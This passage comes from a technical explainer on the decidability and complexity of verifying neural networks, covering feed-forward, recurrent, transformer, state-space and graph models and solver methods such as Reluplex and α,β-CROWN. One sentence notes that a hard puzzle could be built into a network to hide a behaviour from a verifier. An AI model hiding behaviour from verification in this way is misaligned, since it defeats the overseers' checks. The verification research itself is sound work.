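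- Exchanging the input and output in "σ(x) = y" gives the inverse of the sigmoid, σ⁻¹(r) = ln r − ln(1 − r). The same exchange gives the inverse of tanh, tanh⁻¹(r) = ½(ln(1 + r) − ln(1 − r)).
- For r between 0 and 1, the sum σ⁻¹(r) − 2·tanh⁻¹(r) + NLReLU(r) equals ln r, because all the other logarithms cancel. For r ≥ 1, ln r is simply NLReLU(r − 1).
- Exchanging input and output once more turns the logarithm into the exponential function.
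- For positive numbers, x·y is the exponential of ln x + ln y. Zero and negative numbers need a few extra cases.

With r = 0.5, the sum in the second step is 0 − 1.099 + 0.405 = −0.693, which is ln 0.5 after rounding. So every formula of exponential arithmetic can be translated into a formula about small networks. The equivalence holds even for existential questions alone, because every formula of exponential arithmetic has an equivalent existential one. The proof does not show that networks with only sigmoids are equally hard. *Verisig* (2018), a method for verifying control systems that contain neural networks, includes a proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions on their weights.

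Macintyre and Wilkie proved in the 1990s that exponential arithmetic is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Under this unproved conjecture of number theory, if n numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least n of those numbers and their exponentials are algebraically independent. The conjecture matters for decidability because an algorithm must recognise when two expressions with exponentials are exactly equal. Computing more digits can never confirm that they are, although it eventually reveals any difference. If the conjecture holds, such equalities arise only for reasons that algebra can uncover. A proof that sigmoid verification is undecidable would therefore refute the conjecture, so undecidability seems the less likely outcome.

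Adding periodic functions can make the problem undecidable. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that real arithmetic with the exponential function, the sine and the constants π and ln 2 is undecidable. The sine makes the integers definable, since sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is an integer, and integer arithmetic with addition and multiplication is undecidable.

Tolerating a small error avoids Tarski's problem. Suppose a network is unsafe if its output can reach 0. Isac and colleagues report that asking whether the output can reach −ε instead, which allows the solver an error of ε, makes the problem NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks. As with an over-approximation, a "no" proves the network safe, but a "yes" may be a false alarm.

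### Recurrent networks

The decision problem is undecidable for networks that read sequences. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and applies the same layer at every step to compute the next state from the current state and the next item. An output layer turns the final state into a score, and the network accepts the sequence if the score is at least 0.5. The emptiness problem is to decide whether the network accepts any sequence. Many safety questions have this form, such as whether any series of messages leads to a forbidden output.

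If the items come from a finite alphabet, an algorithm can run the network on all strings of length one, then on all strings of length two, and so on. It finds an accepted string if there is one, but otherwise it never stops. Bollig proves that no algorithm can always give the correct answer for recurrent networks with ReLU in the hidden layer and exact rational arithmetic. (Transformers also read strings of any length, but they need a separate analysis.)

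The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm solves in general. Each letter stands for a pair of binary strings, and the question is whether some nonempty sequence of letters gives the same result when its first strings are joined as when its second strings are joined. For example, let a stand for (1, 11) and b for (110, 10). Then ab gives 1110 both times, while ba gives 1101 and 1011.

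A single number can store a binary string. The encoding starts with p = 0 and replaces p with (u + p)/2 for each digit u. The string 1110 produces 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and then 7/16, which is 0.0111 in binary, the original digits in reverse. If every string in the puzzle starts with 1, as one can arrange, different strings give different numbers. The machine keeps one number, p₁, for the left side and another, p₂, for the right, and computes q = ½(p₁ + 1 − p₂), which is ½ exactly when the two sides agree. A classifier tests whether a value is at least some threshold, so a further step computes q·(1 − q), which is at least ¼ only when q is ½.

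Bollig carries out this arithmetic with a probabilistic automaton, a machine with finitely many states that picks its next state at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter it reads. The numbers above are the probabilities of being in certain states, and the recurrent network stores them in its hidden state. Because the automaton's probabilities vary by letter but the network has only one set of weights, Bollig arranges the states so that each can be entered on only one letter. A neuron receives an extra −1 unless its letter has just been read. Since probabilities never exceed 1, the −1 makes the neuron's sum at most 0, and ReLU sets it to 0. The constant in the output layer moves the threshold from ¼ to the score 0.5. An algorithm for emptiness would therefore solve Post's problem, so no such algorithm exists.

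The construction relies on numbers of unlimited length. A string of a million digits needs a million digits of precision, and at any fixed precision the repeated halving eventually loses the oldest digits. If n neurons store 16 bits each and the rounding follows a fixed rule, the hidden state has at most 2¹⁶ⁿ values. An algorithm can then explore which of them the network can reach, so emptiness becomes decidable. One of Bollig's exercises illustrates this with a step function that outputs only 0 or 1. But 100 neurons with 16 bits each have more than 10⁴⁸⁰ possible states. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) shows that verification also remains hard for another kind of network at fixed precision, because PSPACE contains NP and is probably larger.

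### What a worst-case result says about one network

NP-completeness and undecidability apply to infinite classes of questions. Whether a given network satisfies a given property is a single question with a fixed answer, and neither result shows that the answer is hard to find. Katz and colleagues, for example, could check the ACAS Xu networks even though the general problem is NP-complete.

For a given network, the number of neurons that can switch between active and inactive within the input region is a better guide to difficulty than the total number. If only 40 of 10,000 ReLU neurons can switch, the other 9,960 are linear there, leaving at most 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) combinations. Shrinking the region around an image usually lowers this count. This is consistent with the hardness proof for tiny regions, which fixes the region first and then constructs a network whose neurons switch within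 it.

Trained networks may be easier to verify than the worst case, since they are not built from 3SAT puzzles, but none of the theorems above implies this. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that small random changes to the weights would not remove the hard cases either. Verifying one network is therefore weak evidence that another can be verified, especially a larger one. Someone could also deliberately build a hard puzzle into a network to hide a behaviour from a verifier.

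Unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, the theorem rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on all ReLU networks. If NP differs from coNP, as most computer scientists believe, it also implies that some true properties have no short certificate in any proof system.

Undecidability similarly doesn't rule out verifying individual networks. Every sound verifier for recurrent networks must run forever or answer "don't know" on some of them, but a particular network may still have a very short proof. For example, if all its output weights are 0 and the constant is −1, the score is σ(−1), about 0.27, for every string, so the network accepts nothing. Anyone who argues that an AI system cannot be proved safe because verification is undecidable would have to show that this system is among the hard cases, and that its designers could not have chosen one that is easier to verify.

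## Can transformers and graph networks be translated into decidable logics?

Some transformers and graph networks can be translated into decidable logics. For networks that read strings, this depends mostly on whether they can compute only finitely many different numbers, however long the string. If so, a translator can write one formula for each possible value and describe the network in a logic with decidable satisfiability. If averages or sums can take ever more values as the string grows, the network can often do enough arithmetic to make it undecidable whether it accepts any string, as with recurrent networks. For networks that read graphs, the answer also depends on which counts the network can compare.

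### Attention that copies one position

A transformer reads a string of tokens and keeps one vector for each position. In an attention layer, each position combines its own vector with information from other positions. Li and Cotterell (2026) give the usual definition in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*. Three matrices turn each vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. The score of position j for position i is the dot product qᵢ·kⱼ, divided by a constant. A weighting rule turns the scores into weights, and position i receives the weighted sum of the values. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

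Language models use the softmax rule, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. For scores of 2, 1 and 2, the weights are about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The exponential is awkward to analyse, so theorists often use simpler rules, which *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) describes. Average-hard attention divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score, giving 0.5, 0 and 0.5 here. Unique-hard attention gives all the weight to one position with the highest score and breaks ties by a fixed rule. If the leftmost position wins, the weights are 1, 0 and 0.

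A unique-hard-attention transformer therefore copies one vector to each position instead of mixing several. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) allow ties to go to the leftmost or rightmost position, and they allow masking, which hides part of the string. Under strict future masking, a position can only copy from earlier positions, so the first position, which has no earlier ones, receives a zero vector. The transformer accepts a string if a fixed weighted sum of the entries in the last position's final vector is positive.

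Two such attention layers are enough to recognise the language (ab)⁺, which contains ab, abab, ababab and so on. In the first layer, all scores are equal and ties go to the rightmost position, so every position copies its immediate predecessor. ReLU layers then set a flag to 1 at every b that does not directly follow an a, and at every a that directly follows another a. In the second attention layer, the score is the flag, so the last position copies an earlier flagged position if there is one. The transformer accepts if the last letter is b, its own flag is 0 and the copied flag is 0. It accepts abab but rejects abbab, because the third letter's flag is 1.

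### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic describes the same language without any arithmetic. Its formulas are true or false at a position in a string. The simplest ones name the letter there, and "and", "or" and "not" have their usual meaning. The formula "φ since ψ" is true at position n if ψ holds at some earlier position j and φ holds at every position strictly between j and n. "Until" is its mirror image and looks ahead. Bergsträßer and colleagues define the other operators they need from these:

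- Yφ, "φ held at the previous position", is "false since φ". Nothing can satisfy "false", so no position can lie between j and n.
- Pφ, "φ held at some earlier position", is "true since φ".
- Hφ, "φ holds here and held at every earlier position", is φ ∧ ¬P¬φ.

A string belongs to the language of a formula if the formula is true at its last position. For (ab)⁺ the formula is

b ∧ H(b ⇒ Y a) ∧ H((a ∧ Y true) ⇒ Y b)

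The formula holds when the last letter is b, every b directly follows an a, and every a that has a predecessor directly follows a b. The condition "Y true" exempts the first letter, which has no predecessor. Y does what the transformer's first attention layer does, and the P inside H does what the second does.

An algorithm can decide whether a temporal logic formula is satisfiable, so translating transformers into temporal logic would let us verify a property for strings of any length by negating it and checking satisfiability. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) gives the example of a transformer that should accept a string only if every key in it is immediately followed by a value. If φ describes the strings the transformer accepts and ψ describes the requirement, the transformer violates the requirement exactly when φ ∧ ¬ψ is satisfiable.

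### From the transformer to the formula

Yang, Chiang and Angluin gave such a translation in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023). Their translation uses B-RASP as an intermediate step. B-RASP is a small programming language in which every variable holds one bit per position. A program starts with one variable for each letter, which is 1 wherever that letter occurs. Each further line defines a new variable, either as a Boolean combination of earlier variables at the same position or by an attention operation. The attention operation looks for the rightmost (or leftmost) position j that the mask allows and where a condition S holds. It returns the truth value of a second condition V at j, or a default D if no such j exists.

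Suppose the operation looks only at earlier positions and takes the rightmost, and S and V depend only on j. Its translation is then

(¬S since (S ∧ V)) ∨ (¬P S ∧ D)

The left half requires an earlier position where S and V both hold, with no S between it and the current position, so it is the rightmost S before the current position. The right half covers the case where no earlier position satisfies S.

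The condition S may also compare j with the current position i, for example by requiring both to have the same bit. The translation then needs a separate case for each value. If the bit at i is 1, the formula looks for the last earlier 1, and if it is 0, for the last earlier 0. Matching ten bits takes 1,024 cases, so the formula can be exponentially longer than the program. The step from the transformer to B-RASP, which encodes numbers as bits, adds a second exponential, making the whole translation doubly exponential.

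Bergsträßer and colleagues remove one of the two exponentials by translating the transformer directly. They first prove that every number in its computation fits in polynomially many bits, regardless of the string's length. This bound holds because attention copies vectors instead of averaging them, so a longer string produces no new fractions. The translator can then list every vector each layer could produce and, for each one, write a formula that is true at the positions where that vector occurs.

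Suppose a position in an attention layer with future masking and rightmost tie-breaking holds the vector v. The translator computes every possible vector's score against v in advance, so the formula needs no arithmetic. The position copies a vector u exactly when no earlier position holds a vector that scores higher than u and the latest earlier position with the same score as u holds u. "Since" and P can express both conditions. If the vectors have p bits, each layer lengthens the formulas by a factor of roughly 2ᵖ, and L layers lengthen them by roughly 2ᵖᴸ, which is still a single exponential.

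In the other direction, every temporal formula has an equivalent transformer of polynomial size. Masked unique-hard-attention transformers without position encodings therefore recognise exactly the languages that temporal logic can define, known as the star-free languages. These include (ab)⁺ but not (aa)*, so no transformer of this kind can check whether a string of a's has even length.

### Why emptiness needs exponential memory

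Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that emptiness for these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. No fast algorithm can exist for such problems, whereas one might still be found for NP-complete problems.

The upper bound follows from the translation. Deciding a temporal formula takes memory polynomial in its length, and the formula is exponentially longer than the transformer. The lower bound uses transformers that check counters. One B-RASP example accepts strings of the form

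0000a#0001b#0010c#…#1111b#

in which four-bit blocks count from 0 to 15 and only certain pairs of letters may follow each other. At every #, attention finds the previous #, and a Boolean condition checks that the counter has gone up by one. With N bits, the shortest accepted string has 2ᴺ blocks, although the program grows only polynomially with N.

If the counter can restart at zero, the string becomes a grid with 2ᴺ columns and any number of rows. The transformer can then attend from each # to the most recent earlier # with the same N counter bits, which is in the same column of the previous row. The attention score is the number of matching bits, so it is highest when all N match. This lets the transformer check every cell against its horizontal and vertical neighbours. The grid can record the run of a Turing machine with 2ᴺ memory cells, one row per step. Deciding emptiness means deciding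 whether any such run succeeds, which can require exponential memory.

The same construction shows that no translation into temporal logic can avoid the exponential growth. For some transformers of size polynomial in n, the shortest accepted string has length at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6. A satisfiable temporal formula always has a model at most exponentially longer than the formula, so a formula describing such a transformer must be exponentially long in n. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same strings, known as equivalence, is also EXPSPACE-complete.

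These results depend on the tie-breaking rule. If every layer looks only at earlier positions and takes the leftmost match, the translation needs only the operator P. Satisfiability is NP-complete for that part of temporal logic, so the complexity of emptiness drops to NEXPTIME, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. A leftmost rule always selects the first match in the string, so attention from a position can no longer reach the same column in the previous row.

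### What averaging changes

When attention averages over its inputs, longer strings can produce new values. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that emptiness, the question of whether a transformer accepts any string at all, is undecidable for transformers with two layers of softmax or average-hard attention, even without masking or position encodings. These transformers ignore the order of the letters and use only how many times each one occurs, but they can multiply those counts.

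A transformer can test whether the number of a's times the number of b's equals the number of c's. For example, the string aabbbcccccc followed by an end marker has 12 positions. If all attention scores are equal, both attention rules compute a plain average, so the first layer can give every position the share of each symbol: 1/6 for a, 1/4 for b, 1/2 for c and 1/12 for the end marker. A ReLU network then keeps the share of b at every a and puts 0 everywhere else. The second layer averages these values and gets 2 × ¼ ÷ 12 = 1/24, which is the number of a's times the number of b's, divided by 12². Keeping the share of c only at the end marker and averaging gives ½ ÷ 12 = 1/24, which is the number of c's divided by 12². The two results are equal because 2 × 3 = 6.

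Sums are even easier to test, and any polynomial equation can be broken down into sums and products of two numbers. Whether such a network accepts at least one string can therefore depend on whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Deciding whether a solution exists is Hilbert's tenth problem, and Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm solves it. The computation needs only logarithmic precision, meaning that the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the string's length. With a fixed number of bits, the shares in a very long string become too small to represent, and the network can no longer count correctly.

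Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange had earlier proved undecidability for a more elaborate design, also at logarithmic precision. Their encoders use average-hard attention, ReLU networks inside the score, and position encodings that contain the position number i and the sum 1 + 2 + … + i. They proved this by reduction from a tiling puzzle. They then looked for restrictions that make the problem decidable. Limiting the input to at most n tokens does so, because an algorithm can then try every string. The problem is NP-complete if n is written in unary, as n strokes, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary, where ten digits allow about a thousand tokens.

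The results rest on different assumptions:

| Attention and position information | Precision and length | Emptiness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique-hard, with masking | Rational or fixed precision, any length | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Unique-hard, only earlier positions, leftmost ties | Rational or fixed precision, any length | In NEXPTIME | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
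| Softmax or average-hard, no masking or positions | Unbounded or logarithmic precision, any length | Undecidable | Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues |
| Average-hard, with position numbers and their sums | Unbounded or logarithmic precision, any length | Undecidable | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| The same | At most n tokens | NP-complete (n in strokes) or NEXPTIME-complete (n in binary) | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
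| Softmax or average-hard, periodic positions | Fixed precision, any length | In NEXPTIME | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Softmax or average-hard, arbitrary positions | Fixed precision, any length | Decidable and NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |

Because of masking, fixed precision gives EXPSPACE-completeness for masked transformers with rightmost ties but membership in NEXPTIME for encoders with periodic positions. NEXPTIME is contained in EXPSPACE and is probably smaller. In the encoders, every position attends to the whole string, and order enters only through the position encodings, so attention cannot distinguish two equal tokens a whole number of periods apart. A masked transformer with rightmost ties can find the latest match however far back it lies, and the grid construction depends on this.

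A deployed language model has fixed precision and a limited context, so questions about a single pass through it are decidable. This is little practical help, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 tokens. A single pass also produces only one token. Lin and Barcelo note that the theoretical model becomes Turing-complete when it feeds its output back in and continues until it produces a stopping symbol.

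The unique-hard results do not describe softmax networks exactly, but Li and Cotterell report that fixed-precision transformers with global softmax attention correspond to the part of temporal logic whose only temporal operator is P. Without position encodings, such a network cannot even recognise the strings that end in a, because P doesn't distinguish the last token from earlier ones. They prove that local attention, which covers only a fixed number of preceding tokens, adds the operator Y when its window is one token wide. In their experiments, models with both kinds of attention generalised more reliably to longer strings and predicted ordinary text better than those with global attention alone. So the logic can help predict some behaviour of trained networks, although Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly softmax transformers can describe languages compared with temporal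 formulas.

### State-space models

State-space models are an alternative to transformers for language. Like a recurrent network, they keep a hidden state h, but each layer updates it linearly:

hₜ = A(xₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current input, and a ReLU network computes the layer's output from hₜ and xₜ. In a diagonal model, the matrix A may depend on the input but has non-zero entries only on its diagonal. In a time-invariant model, A can have any entries but stays the same at every step.

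In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) prove that emptiness is undecidable for both kinds, even at logarithmic precision. Their proof uses a Minsky machine, a simple program that can increase two counters, decrease them and test them for zero. The input string lists the steps of a run, and the hidden state tracks the counters by adding up the +1s and −1s. The model checks that each step is legal. Deciding whether a model accepts some string of at most n letters, with n written in unary, is NP-complete.

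With a constant number of bits per value, emptiness for diagonal models is PSPACE-complete, meaning that polynomial memory is enough and, in the worst case, necessary. Masked transformers need far more, namely exponential memory. A diagonal model's hidden state has at most exponentially many values, as in a recurrent network, whereas a transformer can look back at the whole string. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that a finite automaton equivalent to a transformer may need doubly exponentially many states.

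Alsmann and Lange prove hardness by translating temporal formulas into state-space models, the reverse of what a verifier needs. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, use similar translations to compare state-space model designs. Diagonal models with fixed precision can express every past-time temporal formula but cannot recognise (aa)*, because their output eventually settles when the same letter keeps repeating and can no longer alternate between even and odd. A time-invariant model can recognise (aa)* with a matrix that swaps two entries of the state at each step. Recognising the strings aⁿbⁿcⁿ requires logarithmic precision because the model must compare unlimited counts.

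### Graph networks and counting

A graph neural network takes a graph of any size with coloured nodes and computes a vector for each node. For example, the nodes may be atoms and the edges chemical bonds. *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024) defines each layer as adding up weighted versions of a node's own vector, the sum of its neighbours' vectors (local aggregation), the sum of all vectors in the graph (global readout), and a constant, then applying an activation function. The network accepts a node if the first entry of the node's final vector is at least ½.

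Modal logic with counting is the logic that matches local aggregation. Its formulas are true or false at a node and can count the neighbours that satisfy another formula, as in "at least two neighbours are red". Truncated ReLU, which returns 0 for inputs below 0, 1 for inputs above 1 and the input itself in between, can test such a count. If s is the number of red neighbours, the truncated ReLU of s − 1 is 0 when s is 0 or 1, and 1 when s is larger. Nested statements, such as "at least two neighbours have a blue neighbour", take one layer per level of nesting.

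Barceló and colleagues, as Benedikt and colleagues recount, showed in 2020 that local networks with truncated ReLU match this logic exactly among classifiers that first-order logic can express. But the networks can also compare counts. "Twice as many green neighbours as red ones" is not a first-order property, because it holds for 2 and 1, 4 and 2, and so on without limit. Benedikt and colleagues therefore use Presburger quantifiers, which state linear inequalities between numbers of neighbours:

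#(green neighbours) − 2·#(red neighbours) = 0

With these quantifiers, every local network with truncated ReLU and rational weights has an equivalent formula. As with unique-hard attention, the translation works because only finitely many values can occur. For example, if every weight is a multiple of 1/10, every value after three layers is a multiple of 1/1,000 between 0 and 1, so there are at most 1,001 of them. A formula for each value can then specify how many neighbours must have each value in the previous layer.

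The known complexity results are better for local networks than for transformers. Nunn and colleagues proved in 2024 that verification is PSPACE-complete for local networks with truncated ReLU and integer weights, and Benedikt and colleagues proved a very similar result for a wider class. With ordinary ReLU, the values have no upper limit, and some of the decidability results fail.

Verification can become undecidable when a layer mixes local and global sums, even with truncated ReLU. Suppose each red node has edges to as many green nodes as there are blue nodes in the whole graph, and each green node has an incoming edge from exactly one red node. Then the number of green nodes is the number of red nodes times the number of blue nodes. Comparing counts of a node's neighbours with counts over the whole graph is therefore enough to express multiplication, and so to encode Hilbert's tenth problem,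 which is undecidable.

*Deciding two-variable logic with global and local Presburger quantification* (Benedikt, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is decidable again if no layer uses both local and global sums. This covers the common design in which global readout appears only at the end, provided the activation is truncated ReLU. The paper gives no tight complexity bound for this case. If the network follows only outgoing edges, satisfiability of the corresponding logic is NEXPTIME-complete, and it stays decidable even when local and global counts are mixed. The multiplication example fails there because a green node cannot count its incoming edges.

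All these results assume that the network adds up the vectors of each node's neighbours. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* points out that some graph networks take the maximum, the average or an attention-weighted sum instead.

### Trained models

Nobody appears to have run any of these translations on a trained transformer, state-space model or graph network. Li and Cotterell trained transformers, as did Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, but they did so to find out which languages the networks learn. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange cite several methods for verifying trained transformers, all of them incomplete. Bergsträßer and colleagues write that transformers remain "largely out of reach" of the practical tools that exist for feed-forward networks.

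The direct translation would fail on even a small model because it writes a formula for every vector that a layer might produce. If each position has a vector of 64 numbers with 16 bits each, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible vectors, or about 10³⁰⁸. A practical tool would have to represent large sets of vectors by short conditions instead of listing each vector. Model checkers for hardware already use symbolic methods of this kind, and Bergsträßer and colleagues propose adapting them to transformers. They also suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode large counters, since their hardness proof depends on such counters. Whether training produces compact networks that can count this way is an open question, and they describe the evidence so far as mixed.

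## How do solvers answer these questions in practice, and how large a network can they handle?

For trained feed-forward networks, practical verifiers do exist. They search for an input that violates the property, and they differ mainly in how they avoid checking every combination of ReLU cases. Bollig's maximum network is small enough to follow each method by hand:

y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂) and h₃ = ReLU(−x₂)

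Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the claim is that y ≤ 1. The claim is true because the larger of two such numbers is at most 1, but a solver has only the network's weights to work with.

### Case splitting with the simplex method

Linear programming means finding the largest value of a linear expression under linear inequalities, or showing that no values satisfy them all. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves from one corner of the permitted region to a neighbouring one until no move improves the result. Running it once for every combination of ReLU cases is impractical for the ACAS Xu networks, because each network's 300 neurons allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

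Reluplex, the solver from 2017, puts off choosing cases for as long as possible. It gives each neuron two variables, the weighted sum z and the output h, and at first lets them vary almost independently. For the maximum network, it looks for values with y > 1 and might find x₁ = x₂ = 1, z₁ = 0 and h₁ = 0.5, which give y = 1.5. These values satisfy all the linear constraints, but h₁ should be 0, because the ReLU of 0 is 0.

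Reluplex then tries to repair the pair. Lowering h₁ to 0 reduces y to 1, and raising z₁ to 0.5 by lowering x₂ to 0.5 also gives y = 1, so neither repair satisfies y > 1. When repairs to the same neuron keep failing, Reluplex splits on that neuron. In both cases of the split, y equals one of the two inputs, which contradicts y > 1, so the claim holds. In a larger network, the hope is that most neurons never need a split.

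*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original running times on the ACAS Xu networks ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In that competition, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question, and the fastest took about two seconds on many of them. Better hardware accounts for part of the speedup, but the algorithms have also changed.

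### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming is linear programming in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Such a variable can record which case of a ReLU applies. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The translator adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, together with four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

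If a = 0, the third inequality forces h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. The inequalities therefore express both cases of ReLU without an "or".

A neuron whose sum cannot change sign within the input region is stable and needs no such variable. In the example, x₂ is never negative, so h₂ = x₂ and h₃ = 0. Only the first neuron is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1.

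A general-purpose optimiser, such as the commercial program Gurobi, can look for the largest possible y and will return exactly 1. This also shows that y ≤ 1.2 is true and y ≤ 0.9 is false. The verifier α,β-CROWN still uses this formulation for smaller networks, but the search usually takes too long for larger ones. The search also depends on good values for l and u, which the verifier has to compute first.

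### Propagating bounds

The fastest way to get l and u is to pass intervals through the network layer by layer. For the upper end of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. For the lower end, it does the reverse. ReLU then replaces any negative end with 0. This takes little more time than running the network twice.

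In the example, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. h₂ has the same range as h₁, and h₃ is 0. Adding the upper bounds gives y ≤ 2, which is true but too weak to prove the claim. y could reach 2 only if h₁ and h₂ were both 1, but h₁ = 1 requires x₂ = 0 and h₂ = 1 requires x₂ = 1. Intervals describe each neuron separately, so they cannot express that both neurons depend on the same x₂.

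This error grows with depth. In the two-stage network for the maximum of four numbers, interval bounds on the output reach 4. In a ten-stage network with 1,024 inputs, they reach 1,024, although the true maximum is still 1.

### The triangle relaxation

Better bounds keep track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. One way to obtain them is to take the mixed-integer formulation and let a be any number from 0 to 1. The two upper limits on h in the example are then h ≤ a and h ≤ z + 1 − a. The choice of a that leaves the most room for h makes the two limits equal, which happens at a = (z + 1)/2. The variable a drops out, leaving the same over-approximation as for the single neuron earlier:

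h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ (z + 1)/2

On a graph of h against z, these inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). For general bounds l and u on z, the upper side is the line h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l). The ReLU curve runs along the two lower sides. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains this curve, so no set of linear inequalities joined by "and" can describe a single neuron more tightly.

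For the maximum network, the relaxation gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2

The right-hand side has a maximum of 1.5, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. This bound is tighter than 2 but still doesn't prove the claim. The values that reach 1.5 include h₁ = 0.5, but the network computes h₁ = 0 for this input, so they form a false counterexample.

The triangle's tightness depends on the bounds l and u. If the only known bounds on x₁ − x₂ were −10 and 10, the upper side would be h₁ ≤ (z₁ + 10)/2 and the bound on y would be 6, which is looser than the interval bound. Loose bounds in early layers therefore loosen the bounds in later layers by widening the triangles there. In the ten-stage network for 1,024 inputs, the triangle bound grows by half at each stage and ends at about 58.

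The example needed only substitution, which verifiers can also use on large networks. They start from the output and replace each neuron with a linear bound in terms of the previous layer until only the network's inputs remain. This method, called linear bound propagation, consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the α,β-CROWN verifier builds on this method.

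The triangle has two lower sides, but each substitution needs a single line below ReLU as well as one above it. Any line h ≥ α·z with a slope α from 0 to 1 is valid, but the best slope depends on the claim. To prove y ≥ x₁ for the maximum network, the verifier needs α = 1, which gives y ≥ (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁. With α = 0 it gets only y ≥ x₂, and x₂ can be as much as 1 less than x₁. To prove y ≥ x₂, it needs α = 0. The "α" in α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes, which the program adjusts by gradient ascent.

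Other tools pass sets of vectors forwards through the layers. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, use zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached by adding any combination of certain fixed vectors to a centre, with each coefficient between −1 and 1. Two neurons that depend on the same input share a coefficient, so a zonotope can describe how their values vary together, which separate intervals for each neuron cannot.

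### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines relaxation with case splitting. When the relaxed bound is too weak to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem in two and computes a new bound for each part. It drops every part whose bound proves the property and keeps splitting the others.

The verifier needs only one split for the maximum network. The triangle bound of 1.5 exceeds 1, so the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂, the only unstable neuron. The network is exactly linear on each part and its bound there is 1, which completes the proof.

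| Method | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 |
| Triangle relaxation | 1.5 |
| Triangle relaxation after one split | 1 |

The order of the splits can matter far more than the number of neurons. The network for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 unstable neurons, one for each comparison. If the verifier splits on the last comparison first, the output in each part equals the result of one half of the network, so the verifier can ignore the other half. Continuing this way produces 1,024 parts. If the verifier instead starts with the 512 comparisons in the first stage, it must split on all of them before it can finish any part, which produces more than 10¹⁵⁴ parts. In a trained network nobody knows the best order in advance, so verifiers choose one by rules of thumb, and a poor rule can produce too many parts to check even when another order would produce few.

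A verifier can also split the input region, which tends to work well when there are few inputs. In the example, if the verifier cuts the square of possible inputs into squares of side 0.1 and uses intervals in each, it proves y ≤ 1.1. With side 0.01 it proves y ≤ 1.01, but it can't prove y ≤ 1 this way with any number of squares, so splitting doesn't always finish. For an image with 3,072 colour values, halving every input range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² parts. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLU neurons in larger networks.

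Splitting on a neuron adds a condition, such as x₁ ≤ x₂, that plain bound propagation does not use. Suppose the verifier wants to prove y ≥ x₁ in the part where x₁ ≤ x₂. There y = x₂, so it must show that x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0, but over the whole square the smallest value of x₂ − x₁ is −1. The verifier therefore adds β·(x₁ − x₂) for some β ≥ 0. This term is never positive in this part, so the sum is a valid lower bound on x₂ − x₁. With β = 1 the sum is 0 everywhere, which proves the claim. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for these multipliers, which let the program process many parts at once on a GPU without solving a linear program for each.

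NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses another technique from SMT solvers. When a combination of cases leads to a contradiction, the program adds a constraint that forbids it. If only three of fifty chosen cases caused the contradiction, the constraint rules out every other part of the search that contains those three. Recent versions of α,β-CROWN also add cutting planes, which are inequalities that involve several neurons at once and remove some of the false solutions allowed by using a separate triangle for each neuron.

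### What the competitions measure

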